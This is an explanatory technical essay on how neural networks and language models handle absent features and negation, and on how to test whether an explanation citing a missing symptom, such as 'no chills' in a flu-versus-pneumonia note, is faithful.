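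Stated absences can be a bigger problem. A note that says "no chills" still contains the word "chills", which a classifier may have learned to associate with pneumonia. If a model then explained its answer of flu by saying "there are no chills", it would appear to have cited evidence against flu. Patil's classifier also considers pairs of words, which could in principle capture "no chills". But Patil, who used the scikit-learn software, first removed stop words (very common words). If Patil used scikit-learn's built-in English list, which includes "no", this step turned "no chills" into "chills".

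### Two ways to make absences visible

Hesse and colleagues propose *non-target attribution*, a change to attribution that explains the score for one class on inputs that belong to other classes. For example, chills may seldom be mentioned in notes about flu patients but often in notes about pneumonia patients. Attributing the flu score on a pneumonia note can therefore give the word "chills" a negative value, showing that it lowers the flu score.

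Hesse and colleagues' other proposal concerns *feature visualization*, which finds or generates inputs that strongly activate a unit. If the unit encodes an absence, those inputs will lack the concept the researcher is looking for, so they also search for inputs that minimize its activation. In the toy model, both changes revealed the role of the green pixel.

Non-target attribution takes more computing, and the amount grows with the number of classes. To reduce it, the researchers can compute the attribution only on images that contain a unit's least activating patches. With ten such images per unit, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random images. The high value for random images suggests that the signal is noisy or that suppressing features are common, and Hesse and colleagues accept that a negative value does not by itself establish an encoded absence. The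 value also comes from a different input than the one being explained, so to find out whether missing chills affected the answer to a particular note, the tester still has to add chills to that note.

ReLU, a function that many networks apply after each unit, complicates the search for minimal activation. It turns every negative value into zero, so later layers receive the same input whether an activation was strongly or weakly negative. Hamblin and colleagues therefore doubt that the images with the lowest activation reveal much about a unit's function. In their experiment, people could learn to predict a unit's least activating images from its most activating ones in the first layer of a network, but not in later layers. They recommend studying "maximally tense" images, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, because the unit would activate wrongly on these if it had no negative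 weights. Hesse and colleagues' patch experiment avoids much of this problem by inserting the suppressing pattern into images that excite the unit. VGG19's mean activation stays above zero, so ReLU does not discard the change.

A negative contribution can also be unrelated to the concept's meaning. Networks sometimes store more features than they have units, which is called *superposition*, and the features then interfere with one another. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. As they reduced the number of hidden units to 6, inputs began to contribute positively and negatively to unrelated outputs, and the negative contributions cancelled interference. A negative weight from "chills" to "flu" could likewise cancel interference without reflecting any relation between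 the symptom and the illness.

### A skin-cancer classifier that used a missing patch

Developers who examine only the features that are present may think they have fixed a fault that remains. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this problem by training networks on images in which every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant lesion did. They then tried an existing remedy, which penalises the network during training whenever attribution shows the patch contributing to the correct answer. In a further version, they also penalised any effect of the patch on the score for "malignant", as measured by non-target attribution. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified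 correctly.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Penalty on presence | 96 | 66 | 88 | 17 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 91 | 74 | 88 | 43 |

With the penalty on presence alone, the network seemed much improved on images without patches, averaging 77 per cent. But it recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions when a patch appeared beside them. The penalty had reduced the patch's contribution to "benign" without stopping the patch from lowering the score for "malignant", so the network still treated the patch's absence as evidence of cancer. The explanation "malignant, because there is no coloured patch" would therefore have been faithful, though implausible to dermatologists.

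Adding the second penalty raised the average on images without patches to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on images with no patches at all. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this removed the bias, but their results support a weaker conclusion. A network that ignored the patch would do about equally well with and without it, whereas this network's score on malignant lesions still fell from 88 to 43 per cent when a patch was present.

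### Noticing what a text leaves out

A network can respond to an absence in these ways without being able to identify what is missing, but a language model that writes "because there are no chills" has to identify the missing symptom.

AbsenceBench is a simple test of whether models can detect missing text. Fu and colleagues gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score, F1, is highest when a model lists all the missing lines and no others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. When the researchers instead inserted unrelated lines into the poems and code, the three models they tried scored at least 86.2 at finding them.

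To test their suggestion that attention works poorly on gaps, Fu and colleagues marked each omission with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and even a row of ten underscores raised it to 81.3. These gains fit the suggestion but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where the omissions are and how many there are, which would help a system of any design. Even if the suggestion is correct, a missing symptom can still affect a diagnosis, because a unit with a constant input stays active without any attention to the gap.

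A later model did much better on two of the three tasks. For *Croissant Tasks* (2026), coding agents rebuilt the benchmark and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On computer code it scored 44.7 with the original instructions and 23.4 with more general ones. The code scores were low because the model listed too many lines. With the original instructions, it found 99.9 per cent of the deleted lines but listed about 13 lines per document when fewer than 4 were missing. The comparison with the earlier models is inexact because the agents' first attempt scored much lower, and they then split the work into smaller batches and reran the faulty ones.

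AbsenceBench supplies the complete original, but a clinical note does not come with a list of everything it might have mentioned. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this harder case, where a language model reads the transcript of a consultation and checks the resulting note for errors. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often the model gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight versions of the task, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed one. These models could not reason before answering, but a model from another company that did reason showed a similar difference on the two versions the researchers repeated. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same pattern when a leading model reviewed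 lists of acceptable answers. The model detected wrongly included items more often than it raised false alarms, but it did not do so for missing items.

Turning the search for omissions into a series of checks for presence helped in the clinical study. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This procedure flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the intact ones, while the best of the eight original versions that gave scores flagged 8.3 and 6.5 per cent. A single prompt that described the same steps and allowed the model to reason flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent.

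Once "chills" is on a list, a diagnostic model can look for that word. But it can do this while writing its explanation, after it has already answered "flu", so a correct statement that chills are missing is no evidence that their absence affected the diagnosis.

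## How do language models represent the word "not"?

If a patient's note says "no chills", a language model can attend to those words, which it can't do if the note never mentions chills. But a model that responded to "chills" and ignored "no" would count the note as evidence for pneumonia. Testing whether the denial affected the diagnosis therefore requires knowing how the model distinguishes "no chills" from "chills".

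### Suppression and construction

Networks can often reach an answer by adding up associations. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" favours words related to Rome, "country" favours country names, and "Italy" fits both. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that negation doesn't fit this pattern. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" favours no particular answer, because it can go with any concept, and "amphibian" favours "frog", which is wrong.

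They consider two hypotheses. Under *suppression*, the network raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under *construction*, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation, perhaps one resembling "mammal", which raises the score of "dog".

In the clinical note, suppression in its simplest form would cancel whatever evidence "chills" added for pneumonia, leaving the model roughly where it would have been if the note had not mentioned chills. Construction would give the network a state that stands for "no chills", which later layers could use as evidence for flu. That state would be a language counterpart to the units in vision networks that are more active when a concept is missing.

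### Models respond to "not" and still answer wrongly

To test how language models handle negation, Zhou and colleagues put 162 questions into four templates to make 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is negated ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a") and the other is not ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a"). Each prompt has a suitable answer, in this case "dog" and "frog" respectively. They ran the prompts on six openly available models of about seven billion parameters, none of which had been trained to act as an assistant.

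A model's *accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which negating the prompt moves the logit difference in the right direction, by any amount. Suppose the logit for "frog" is higher than the logit for "dog" by 5 on the prompt without "not" and by 1 on the prompt with it. The model is sensitive to the negation, but its answer to the negated prompt is still wrong.

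| Model | Accuracy without "not" (%) | Accuracy with "not" (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because even the smallest shift counts. But the contrast with accuracy suggests that something in these networks handles "not" correctly and something else overrides it. Zhou and colleagues traced the override to attention in the later layers. They disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by allowing each position to attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information and tends to receive spare attention anyway. The last column of the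 table shows the results. The gains are slightly inflated because the researchers report the best layer for each model on the same prompts. Still, removing part of a network would not normally make it better at a task. The late attention appears to raise the score of whatever usually goes with "amphibian", regardless of the "not".

A model that diagnoses pneumonia from a note containing "no chills" may have represented the negation and then overridden it, and the logit difference can reveal this.

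### The case for construction

Zhou and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1 and Mistral process the word "not". Hidden states can't draw on later positions, so the models can combine "not" with "amphibian" only at "amphibian" or after it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at the end of the negated phrase to detect whether "not" had come before. Its accuracy was almost perfect by layer 4, because attention had already copied the negation to that position.

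The next step happens in the middle of the network. Disabling attention at the last position in the prompt sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts when done around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers, but improved accuracy when done around layer 17. The researchers applied the logit lens to the attention output alone to find out what attention in these layers contributes. The favoured words included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

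Zhou and colleagues used a second language model to review the ten most and ten least favoured words at each layer from 10 to 18. It identified favoured words related to "not Y" for more than 80 per cent of the prompts, and suppressed words related to "Y" for more than 30 per cent. They conclude that both construction and suppression occur, and that construction is more important.

The comparison between 80 and 30 per cent is weaker than it looks because far more words can count as evidence for "not Y" than for "Y". Any word for something that isn't a gas might count as evidence for "not gas", for example, while only words about gases can count for "gas". The annotating model also had up to 90 favoured words to search for each prompt, and in the worked example in its instructions, "Remaining" counts as a sign of "not biodegradable" because what doesn't decompose remains. The percentages measure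 how often each mechanism leaves a recognisable trace, not how much it changes the answer.

Sparse autoencoders provide further but more limited evidence for construction. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features that promoted the right kind of answer in 8 of them. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one such feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The words these features suppressed mostly made no sense.

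### When models repeat the answer they should reject

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested negation on a much larger scale, and their conclusions have a different emphasis. They took questions from six existing benchmarks and negated them in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". After filtering, they had 105,048 pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city but Madrid would be a suitable answer to the second question.

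When a question that a model had answered correctly was negated, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer in 29 per cent of cases and Gemma 3-27B in 63 per cent, with the other models in between. Two commercial models did no better than the best open one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60 per cent. Within the Gemma family, the rate rose with model size, from 39 to 47 to 63 per cent. When an answer changed, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as a different city when the original answer was a city.

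Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had given with confidence. They also favoured certain answers. For example, a model asked for something that is *not* a given country's capital might repeatedly say "Paris", which is wrong only when the country is France. Yoon and colleagues compared questions whose original answer was the model's favourite with questions where it wasn't. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model changed its answer less often when the original answer was its favourite.

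Most of their work on mechanisms uses Gemma 3-12B and cases where the negation succeeded. They first patched the information that attention carries from one group of words to another. They measured how far each patch moved the balance between the original and replacement answers back towards its value without negation. Patching the route from "not" directly to the end of the prompt moved it only 1.3 per cent of the way. Patching the route from "not" to the words that set the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", moved it 15.1 per cent, and patching the route from those words to the end moved it 21.9 per cent. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the negation affects the answer through the phrase it applies to.

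The word "not" changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt in much the same way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted each original state from its negated counterpart and averaged the differences. The individual differences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.853 to this average, where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. To test whether the model uses this *negation direction*, they subtracted it from the hidden states of negated prompts. At layer 24, this raised the share of cases in which the model gave its answer to the original prompt from 4.6 to 41.8 per cent.

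Results were weaker in other models. Removing the direction at the same layer barely changed Llama's rate, from 19.6 to 19.7 per cent, and raised Qwen's only from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent. The choice of layer explains part of this. In a later experiment on factual questions, the researchers removed Llama's direction at layer 14 and kept removing it while the model wrote its answer, which moved the balance between the answers 21 per cent of the way back. The evidence that a shared direction controls the answer is therefore good for Gemma and mixed for the other models.

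After the negation direction appears, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) attend less to the word that would lead to the original answer, here "Spain". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then make particular replacements more likely, such as "Paris", and these tend to be the same whatever answer the question rules out.

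The neurons also suppress the original answer. Yoon and colleagues selected the 256 neurons that seemed to contribute most to the replacement answer and doubled their response to negation. The replacement's probability fell to about a third of what it had been, although it should have risen if these neurons mainly promoted it. The original answer's probability fell nearly 4,000-fold, so most of the shift towards "Paris" came from suppressing "Madrid".

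When models wrongly repeated an answer, the same mechanisms operated more weakly. One head's attention to words like "Spain" dropped from 36 to 9 per cent in successful cases and from 38 to 17 per cent in failures. Amplifying the identified changes in the failed cases made the model drop its original answer about 42 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained Gemma 3-12B to amplify its response to negation, with a larger increase when it had been more confident in its original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58 to 97 per cent on the benchmark used for training and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five.

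### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhou and colleagues find that networks mostly build a representation of "not Y", while Yoon and colleagues find that they suppress the original answer and fall back on a default answer. The results may differ because the prompts differ. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" names the concept to avoid, and many of the negated concepts have a natural complement, as when something that is not a gas is a solid or a liquid. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain the word to avoid. The model would normally retrieve "Madrid" from "Spain", so weakening that retrieval is an obvious way to suppress it. There is also no concept of "not Madrid" to build, only a long list of other cities, and the default answer is as good as any of them.

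The two studies agree on more than their summaries suggest. In both, the negation first reaches the phrase it applies to and then, in the middle layers, the position where the model forms its answer. Both find suppression and promotion together. Their accounts of failure may also describe the same thing. Zhou and colleagues attribute failure to late attention that promotes the usual answer, and Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction too weak to overcome the usual answer. Attention that still retrieves "Madrid" despite the "not" would fit either description. Running both analyses on the same prompts and model would help settle whether the two accounts describe the same failure.

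Their failure rates are harder to compare, because Zhou and colleagues ask which of two given words scores higher, while Yoon and colleagues let the model write any answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also an odd question, and a model could reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The instructions for filtering the questions covered whether they were grammatical, not whether they were natural. "No chills", by contrast, is ordinary in a clinical note, so a model that answers "Madrid" half the time will not necessarily misread half of all denied symptoms.

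The clinical note differs somewhat from both kinds of prompt. It names the negated concept, as Zhou and colleagues' prompts do, but the model has to choose between illnesses rather than between things that are or aren't chills. A tester would have to check each model to find out whether "no chills" leads to construction, suppression or some of each.

### A smaller study of GPT-2

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a much older model, using 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. They replaced the output of individual attention heads and traced the effect of negation mainly to layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12. This location agrees with the larger studies.

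Their measure of success is harder to accept. The Negation Effect Score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one, and they count any score above zero as a failure. This makes sense if the target suits the negated sentence, but suppose the target is "Paris" and the sentences are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". A model that handled "not" correctly would give "Paris" a lower probability after the second sentence, and so would score above zero. The reported failure rate of 100 per cent for capitals, with an average score of 2.04, could therefore mean that "not" correctly made the capital about eight times less probable.

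The interventions are also hard to interpret. Disabling the selected heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs. The study provides stronger evidence that negation is located in the middle layers than for any account of what the heads do there.

### Negation and directions for truth

Negation had already caused problems for probes trained to detect from hidden states whether a model treats a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it. If the probes had learned to detect truth, they should have worked on both.

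Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how language models represent simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and their negations. In each set, a clear direction separated the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for the two sets were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers.

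They suggest that the network represents both whether a statement is true and whether its city and country are closely associated, two features that are easy to confuse. The features agree for "Paris is in France" but differ for "Paris is not in France", which is false even though Paris and France are closely associated. The association also shows in the predictions of a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, which still gave France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

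A little algebra shows how two such features could produce the pattern across layers. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose the hidden state contains t**u** + a**v**, where **u** is the network's direction for truth and **v** its direction for association. Without "not", a equals t, so true and false statements separate along **u** + **v**. With "not", a equals −t, so they separate along **u** − **v**. If **u** and **v** are at right angles, then

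(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|².

When association is the stronger feature, this product is negative and the two separations point in broadly opposite directions. When the features are equally strong, the separations are at right angles, and as truth becomes stronger they get closer to pointing in the same direction. The practical remedy is to train probes on statements together with their opposites. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained this way generalised better, because association then no longer predicts truth.

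Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described a similar two-dimensional structure in several models. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the other reverses when "not" appears. Using both, they classified simple statements as true or false with 94 per cent accuracy. For statements about cities, the reversing direction and Marks and Tegmark's association feature both match the statement's truth value, with the sign flipped if it contains "not", so the two can't be distinguished using these statements alone. When a reader asked whether the general truth direction might itself be a mixture of other features, Bürger replied that they could not rule this out.

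Later work showed that the structure depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring true ones as false. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, so their two-dimensional picture was accurate but described an intermediate stage of the computation. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

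Whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones in a series of increasingly capable models. It reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models do better, especially under negation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating statements did not affect how well probes separated true from false, but it made the model's own stated probability of truth a less reliable indicator of whether they were true. This resembles the gap between sensitivity and accuracy, in that the hidden states can contain a correct response to "not" that the output does not reflect.

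### What this means for a chills probe

Suppose a tester trains a probe for chills on notes that record chills and notes that don't mention them. The probe could learn to detect that the patient has chills, or only that the note mentions chills, because both are true of the first group and neither is true of the second. If it learned only to detect mentions, it would also respond to a "no chills" note, and the tester might conclude that the model had misread the denial when the error was in the probe.

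A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose hidden states record mention of chills along one direction and their presence along another. "Has chills" is (3, 1), "no chills" is (3, −1) and a note that doesn't mention chills is (0, 0). One kind of probe, which Marks and Tegmark also use, subtracts one group's average state from the other's and scores a new state by its dot product with the difference. Comparing "has chills" with the unmentioned version gives a difference of (3, 1). "Has chills" then scores 10 and the unmentioned version scores 0, so the natural cut-off is 5. "No chills" scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, so the probe wrongly classifies it as "has chills". If presence were the stronger feature, with states of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the same method would give "no chills" a score of −8 and correctly reject it. Since the balance between such features can change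 from layer to layer, a probe may fail at one layer and work at another.

Training the probe on "has chills" and "no chills" instead keeps it from relying on whether a note mentions chills, but it may learn to detect the word "no", which is easy to read from the hidden states by layer 4. The probe also could not properly classify a note that doesn't mention chills. In the example, that note would score exactly zero, on the boundary between the two groups.

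The tester therefore needs at least four versions of the note that differ in only one sentence. The table shows how four possible detectors would respond to them.

| Sentence in the note | Detects the word "chills" | Detects "chills" without "no" | Detects that the patient has chills | Detects that the note denies chills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has chills. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The patient has no chills. | yes | no | no | yes |
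| The patient has dry skin. | no | no | no | no |
| The patient's brother abroad has chills. | yes | yes | no | no |

Each column has a different pattern, so the four versions can tell these detectors apart. Only the last version separates a probe for the patient's own chills from a probe for "chills" without "no". The brother is abroad because a relative at home could have passed an infection to the patient, which would make his chills evidence about the patient. A test of a probe for denied chills also needs the sentence "The patient's brother abroad has no chills", because the model's reason is about the patient.

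If every version of the note also contains "no known allergies", a probe can't distinguish the versions just by detecting "no" somewhere in the note. Doctors also write "denies chills" or "without chills". Zhou and colleagues did not study negation built into a word, as in "unhappy". A probe trained on some of these phrasings and tested on others is less likely to pass by recognising one particular word.

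The versions also need a shared position where they can be compared, such as the full stop at the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments suggest that the full stop is a reasonable choice, because the states at the end of a statement and at its punctuation affected whether the model called the statement true. Position also matters in activation patching. If the tester replaces the state at "no" in a middle layer and nothing happens, the denial may still have affected the diagnosis, because attention has already copied it to "chills" and later tokens by that layer.

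Finally, a hidden state can encode that the note denies something without encoding what it denies. Yoon and colleagues' negation direction was much the same for questions about capitals, colours and occupations. To rule this out, the tester can compare how the hidden state changes from "chills" to "no chills" with how it changes from "dry skin" to "no dry skin". Any part the two changes share may reflect negation in general, and only the rest of the first change can be specific to chills.

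## Does adding the missing feature change the decision?

A probe may show that a model has registered the words "no chills", but not that they affected its diagnosis. A tester can test for that effect by changing the case so that the patient has chills and running the model again. Most standard faithfulness tests remove parts of the input instead, which doesn't work when the explanation cites a missing feature.

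### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for explanations that consist of snippets of the input, which they call *rationales*. Let m(x) be the probability of the model's answer given the whole input x, let r be the rationale, and let x \ r be the input with the rationale deleted. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

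If the model relied on the rationale, deleting it should greatly reduce the model's confidence, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only the rationale should leave the model's confidence about the same, so sufficiency should be low, despite its name.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations. Suppose a note mentions fever once and mentions twice that the patient's family has flu, and the model gives flu a probability of 0.90. Deleting "fever" lowers this to 0.60, and a note containing only "fever" gives 0.50. Deleting one mention of the family lowers it only to 0.88, because the other remains, but a note containing only that mention gives 0.85. Fever is then the better explanation by comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.30 against 0.02) and the worse one by sufficiency (a gap of 0.40 against 0.05). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation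 Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur and traces them to different assumptions about what an explanation means.

Deleting words also does some damage regardless of which words are chosen. DeYoung and colleagues measured this by comparing deletion in random order with deletion in the order of importance given by an explanation. On film reviews, the attribution method LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and the random order 0.058, so random deletion did nearly a third as much damage. On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, LIME scored 0.437 and the random order 0.081, which is less than a fifth as much.

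Neither test works for a reason that cites a missing feature. If the note doesn't mention chills, the rationale is empty. Comprehensiveness is then zero whether the reason is true or false, because there is no text to delete. Sufficiency compares the full note with a blank one, which doesn't test whether the absence of chills affected the decision.

If the note says "no chills", the tester can delete the phrase, but the note then omits chills instead of reporting them. Suppose the model gives flu a probability of 0.86 when the note says "no chills", 0.80 when it doesn't mention chills, and 0.42 when it says "chills". Deleting the phrase lowers the probability by only 0.06, which is its comprehensiveness score, while changing it to "chills" lowers the probability by 0.44. Deleting only the word "no" would work, because it turns the denial into a report of chills.

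Shanklin and colleagues also discuss *infidelity*, a measure for explanations that give each feature a number. It is the average squared difference, over a chosen set of edits, between the change in score that the numbers predict and the actual change. It can cover missing features if the edits include adding them. Take the linear model of flu's lead over pneumonia, in which chills have a weight of −3. An explanation that reports −3 for chills correctly predicts that adding them will lower the lead by 3, so its error is 0. An explanation that multiplies weight by value reports 0 for the missing chills, predicts no change and has a squared error of 9. A self-explanation in words gives no number to check, but it does imply a direction, which here is that adding chills should make flu less likely.

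### Searching for the smallest addition

The method of Dhurandhar and colleagues starts from the input and looks for a small addition that would change the answer. Call the input x₀, the addition δ, the original answer t, and the model's score for answer i on the changed input sᵢ. The method chooses δ to minimise

c·f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²,

where f(δ) is sₜ minus the highest score of any other answer, or −κ if that is larger.

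The function f is positive while the original answer scores highest, and it falls as another answer's score approaches and passes the original's. The constant κ sets how large a lead the new answer needs before increasing that lead stops lowering f. The next two terms keep the addition small, and the sum of absolute values, ‖δ‖₁, also pushes most of its entries to exactly zero, so the addition changes few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds strange inputs badly, so this term penalises additions that make the input look unnatural. Without a penalty like this, the search could return a scatter of faint pixels that changes the answer but that no person could call a missing feature.

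The search starts with no addition and adjusts δ in a thousand small steps. After each step, it resets any value that would remove something from the input. It repeats this for nine settings of c, which controls how much weight changing the answer gets relative to keeping the addition small, and returns the smallest addition that changed the answer. Unlike this method, most adversarial attacks can remove parts of the input as well as add to it. If this search could do the same, its result would mix features that had to be present for the decision with features that had to be absent.

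The results are easy to read on handwritten digits, which are white strokes on a black background. For a 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5, so the explanation is "a 3, because that line is absent". For a 4, it found the line that would close the top and make a 9.

Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the answer every time, on digits, invoices and brain scans. But the method keeps only additions that change the answer, so this result shows that the search succeeded, not that people would recognise the additions as missing features. Experts accepted 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk, which suggests that the explanations are plausible.

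The method also selects the foil automatically. One medium-risk invoice could have moved to low or high risk, and the search selected high because that required a smaller addition, which was putting the vendor on a list of forbidden parties. To check "flu rather than pneumonia", the tester would have to replace "the highest score of any other answer" in f with the score for pneumonia. Even then, the search returns only one small addition when several might change the answer. If it returns sputum and the model's explanation cites chills, the explanation may still be correct.

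The add-only rule also depends on knowing what counts as adding. In the digit images, black means no ink, so brightening a pixel adds something. In a photograph, black may be a dog's fur or the night sky. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most typical pixel value of a colour image, such as the median, as "no signal". This might work for a small bird against a plain sky. But in a close-up of a black dog, the typical pixel belongs to the dog, so the method would treat the dog as background. This is less of a problem for a table of symptoms, where each one is marked present or absent, and for a note, where adding a symptom means writing it down.

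### The insertion test

To check a reason the model has already given, the tester doesn't need a search. The feature is known, and what remains is to add it and subtract whatever any similar addition would have done. Let s(x) be the probability of flu on the original note, s(x + X) its probability once the note includes the missing feature X, and s(x + N) its probability after a matched control N. Then

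insertion effect = [s(x) − s(x + X)] − average of [s(x) − s(x + N)].

The table gives invented results for a note that mentions neither chills nor sputum.

| Sentence added | Probability of flu | Drop | Drop less average control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | | |
| She also has dry skin. | 0.76 | 0.04 | |
| She also has a sore toe. | 0.74 | 0.06 | |
| She also has mild sunburn. | 0.72 | 0.08 | |
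| She also has chills. | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| She also has sputum. | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The three controls lower the probability by 0.06 on average. Chills lower it by far more than any control, which supports the claim that their absence mattered. Sputum lowers it by 0.07, no more than sunburn does. Without controls, a tester might have taken that drop as support for the model's explanation.

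The original score s(x) cancels out of the formula, leaving the average score with a control minus the score with chills. The original score is still worth reporting, because a large drop from it under the controls suggests that the model reacts to any edit. When the original probability is close to 1, the tester should also compare odds, because a small fall in probability can then be a large fall in odds. For example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 takes the odds of flu from 99 to 1 down to 19 to 1.

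For a note that says "no chills", the tester replaces the phrase with "chills". In the matched control, the tester instead replaces "no dry skin" with "dry skin" elsewhere in the same note. Testing a version that doesn't mention chills also helps, because it shows how much of the effect comes from the denial. In the earlier figures, removing "no chills" lowered the probability of flu from 0.86 to 0.80, and adding "chills" lowered it further to 0.42. The doctor's denial therefore contributed 0.06 of the 0.44 difference, and the other 0.38 would remain if the original note had not mentioned chills.

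#### Absences that work together

The result for sputum might change if the patient also had chills. Suppose adding both symptoms lowers the probability of flu to 0.20, while adding two neutral sentences lowers it to 0.70. The joint effect is then 0.50. Chills alone had an effect of 0.32, so sputum adds 0.18 to the effect when the patient has chills, compared with 0.01 on its own.

One way to divide the 0.50 between the two symptoms is to average what each contributes when added first and when added second. Chills contribute 0.32 when added first and 0.49 when added second, an average of 0.405. Sputum contributes 0.01 and 0.18, an average of 0.095. These averages, called Shapley values, summarize the two symptoms fairly, but the explanation is about this note, where the patient has no chills, and they hide that the missing sputum had almost no effect here. Testing every combination shows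 this, but the number of versions of the note doubles with each cited absence, from four for two absences to 32 for five.

#### Wording, position and chance

The effect of chills may depend on how and where the note mentions them. "Shaking chills for three days" is stronger evidence of pneumonia than "felt a bit shivery", and a symptom in the opening line may affect the answer more than one at the end. The tester should choose several wordings and positions before seeing any results, use the same positions for the controls, and report the spread as well as the average. A tester who tried many versions and reported only the one that changed the answer would make nearly any missing feature look important.

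Controls must also match the added feature in content. "Dry skin" matches "chills" in length and grammar, but it doesn't make the patient sound as ill. "Broken finger" would be a better control for severity, but it would be more out of place in a note about a cough.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and small changes in spacing, capitalization or punctuation can alter its answer. The effect of one part of the input can also depend on the other parts. A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, and an unnatural edit may make it refuse to answer.

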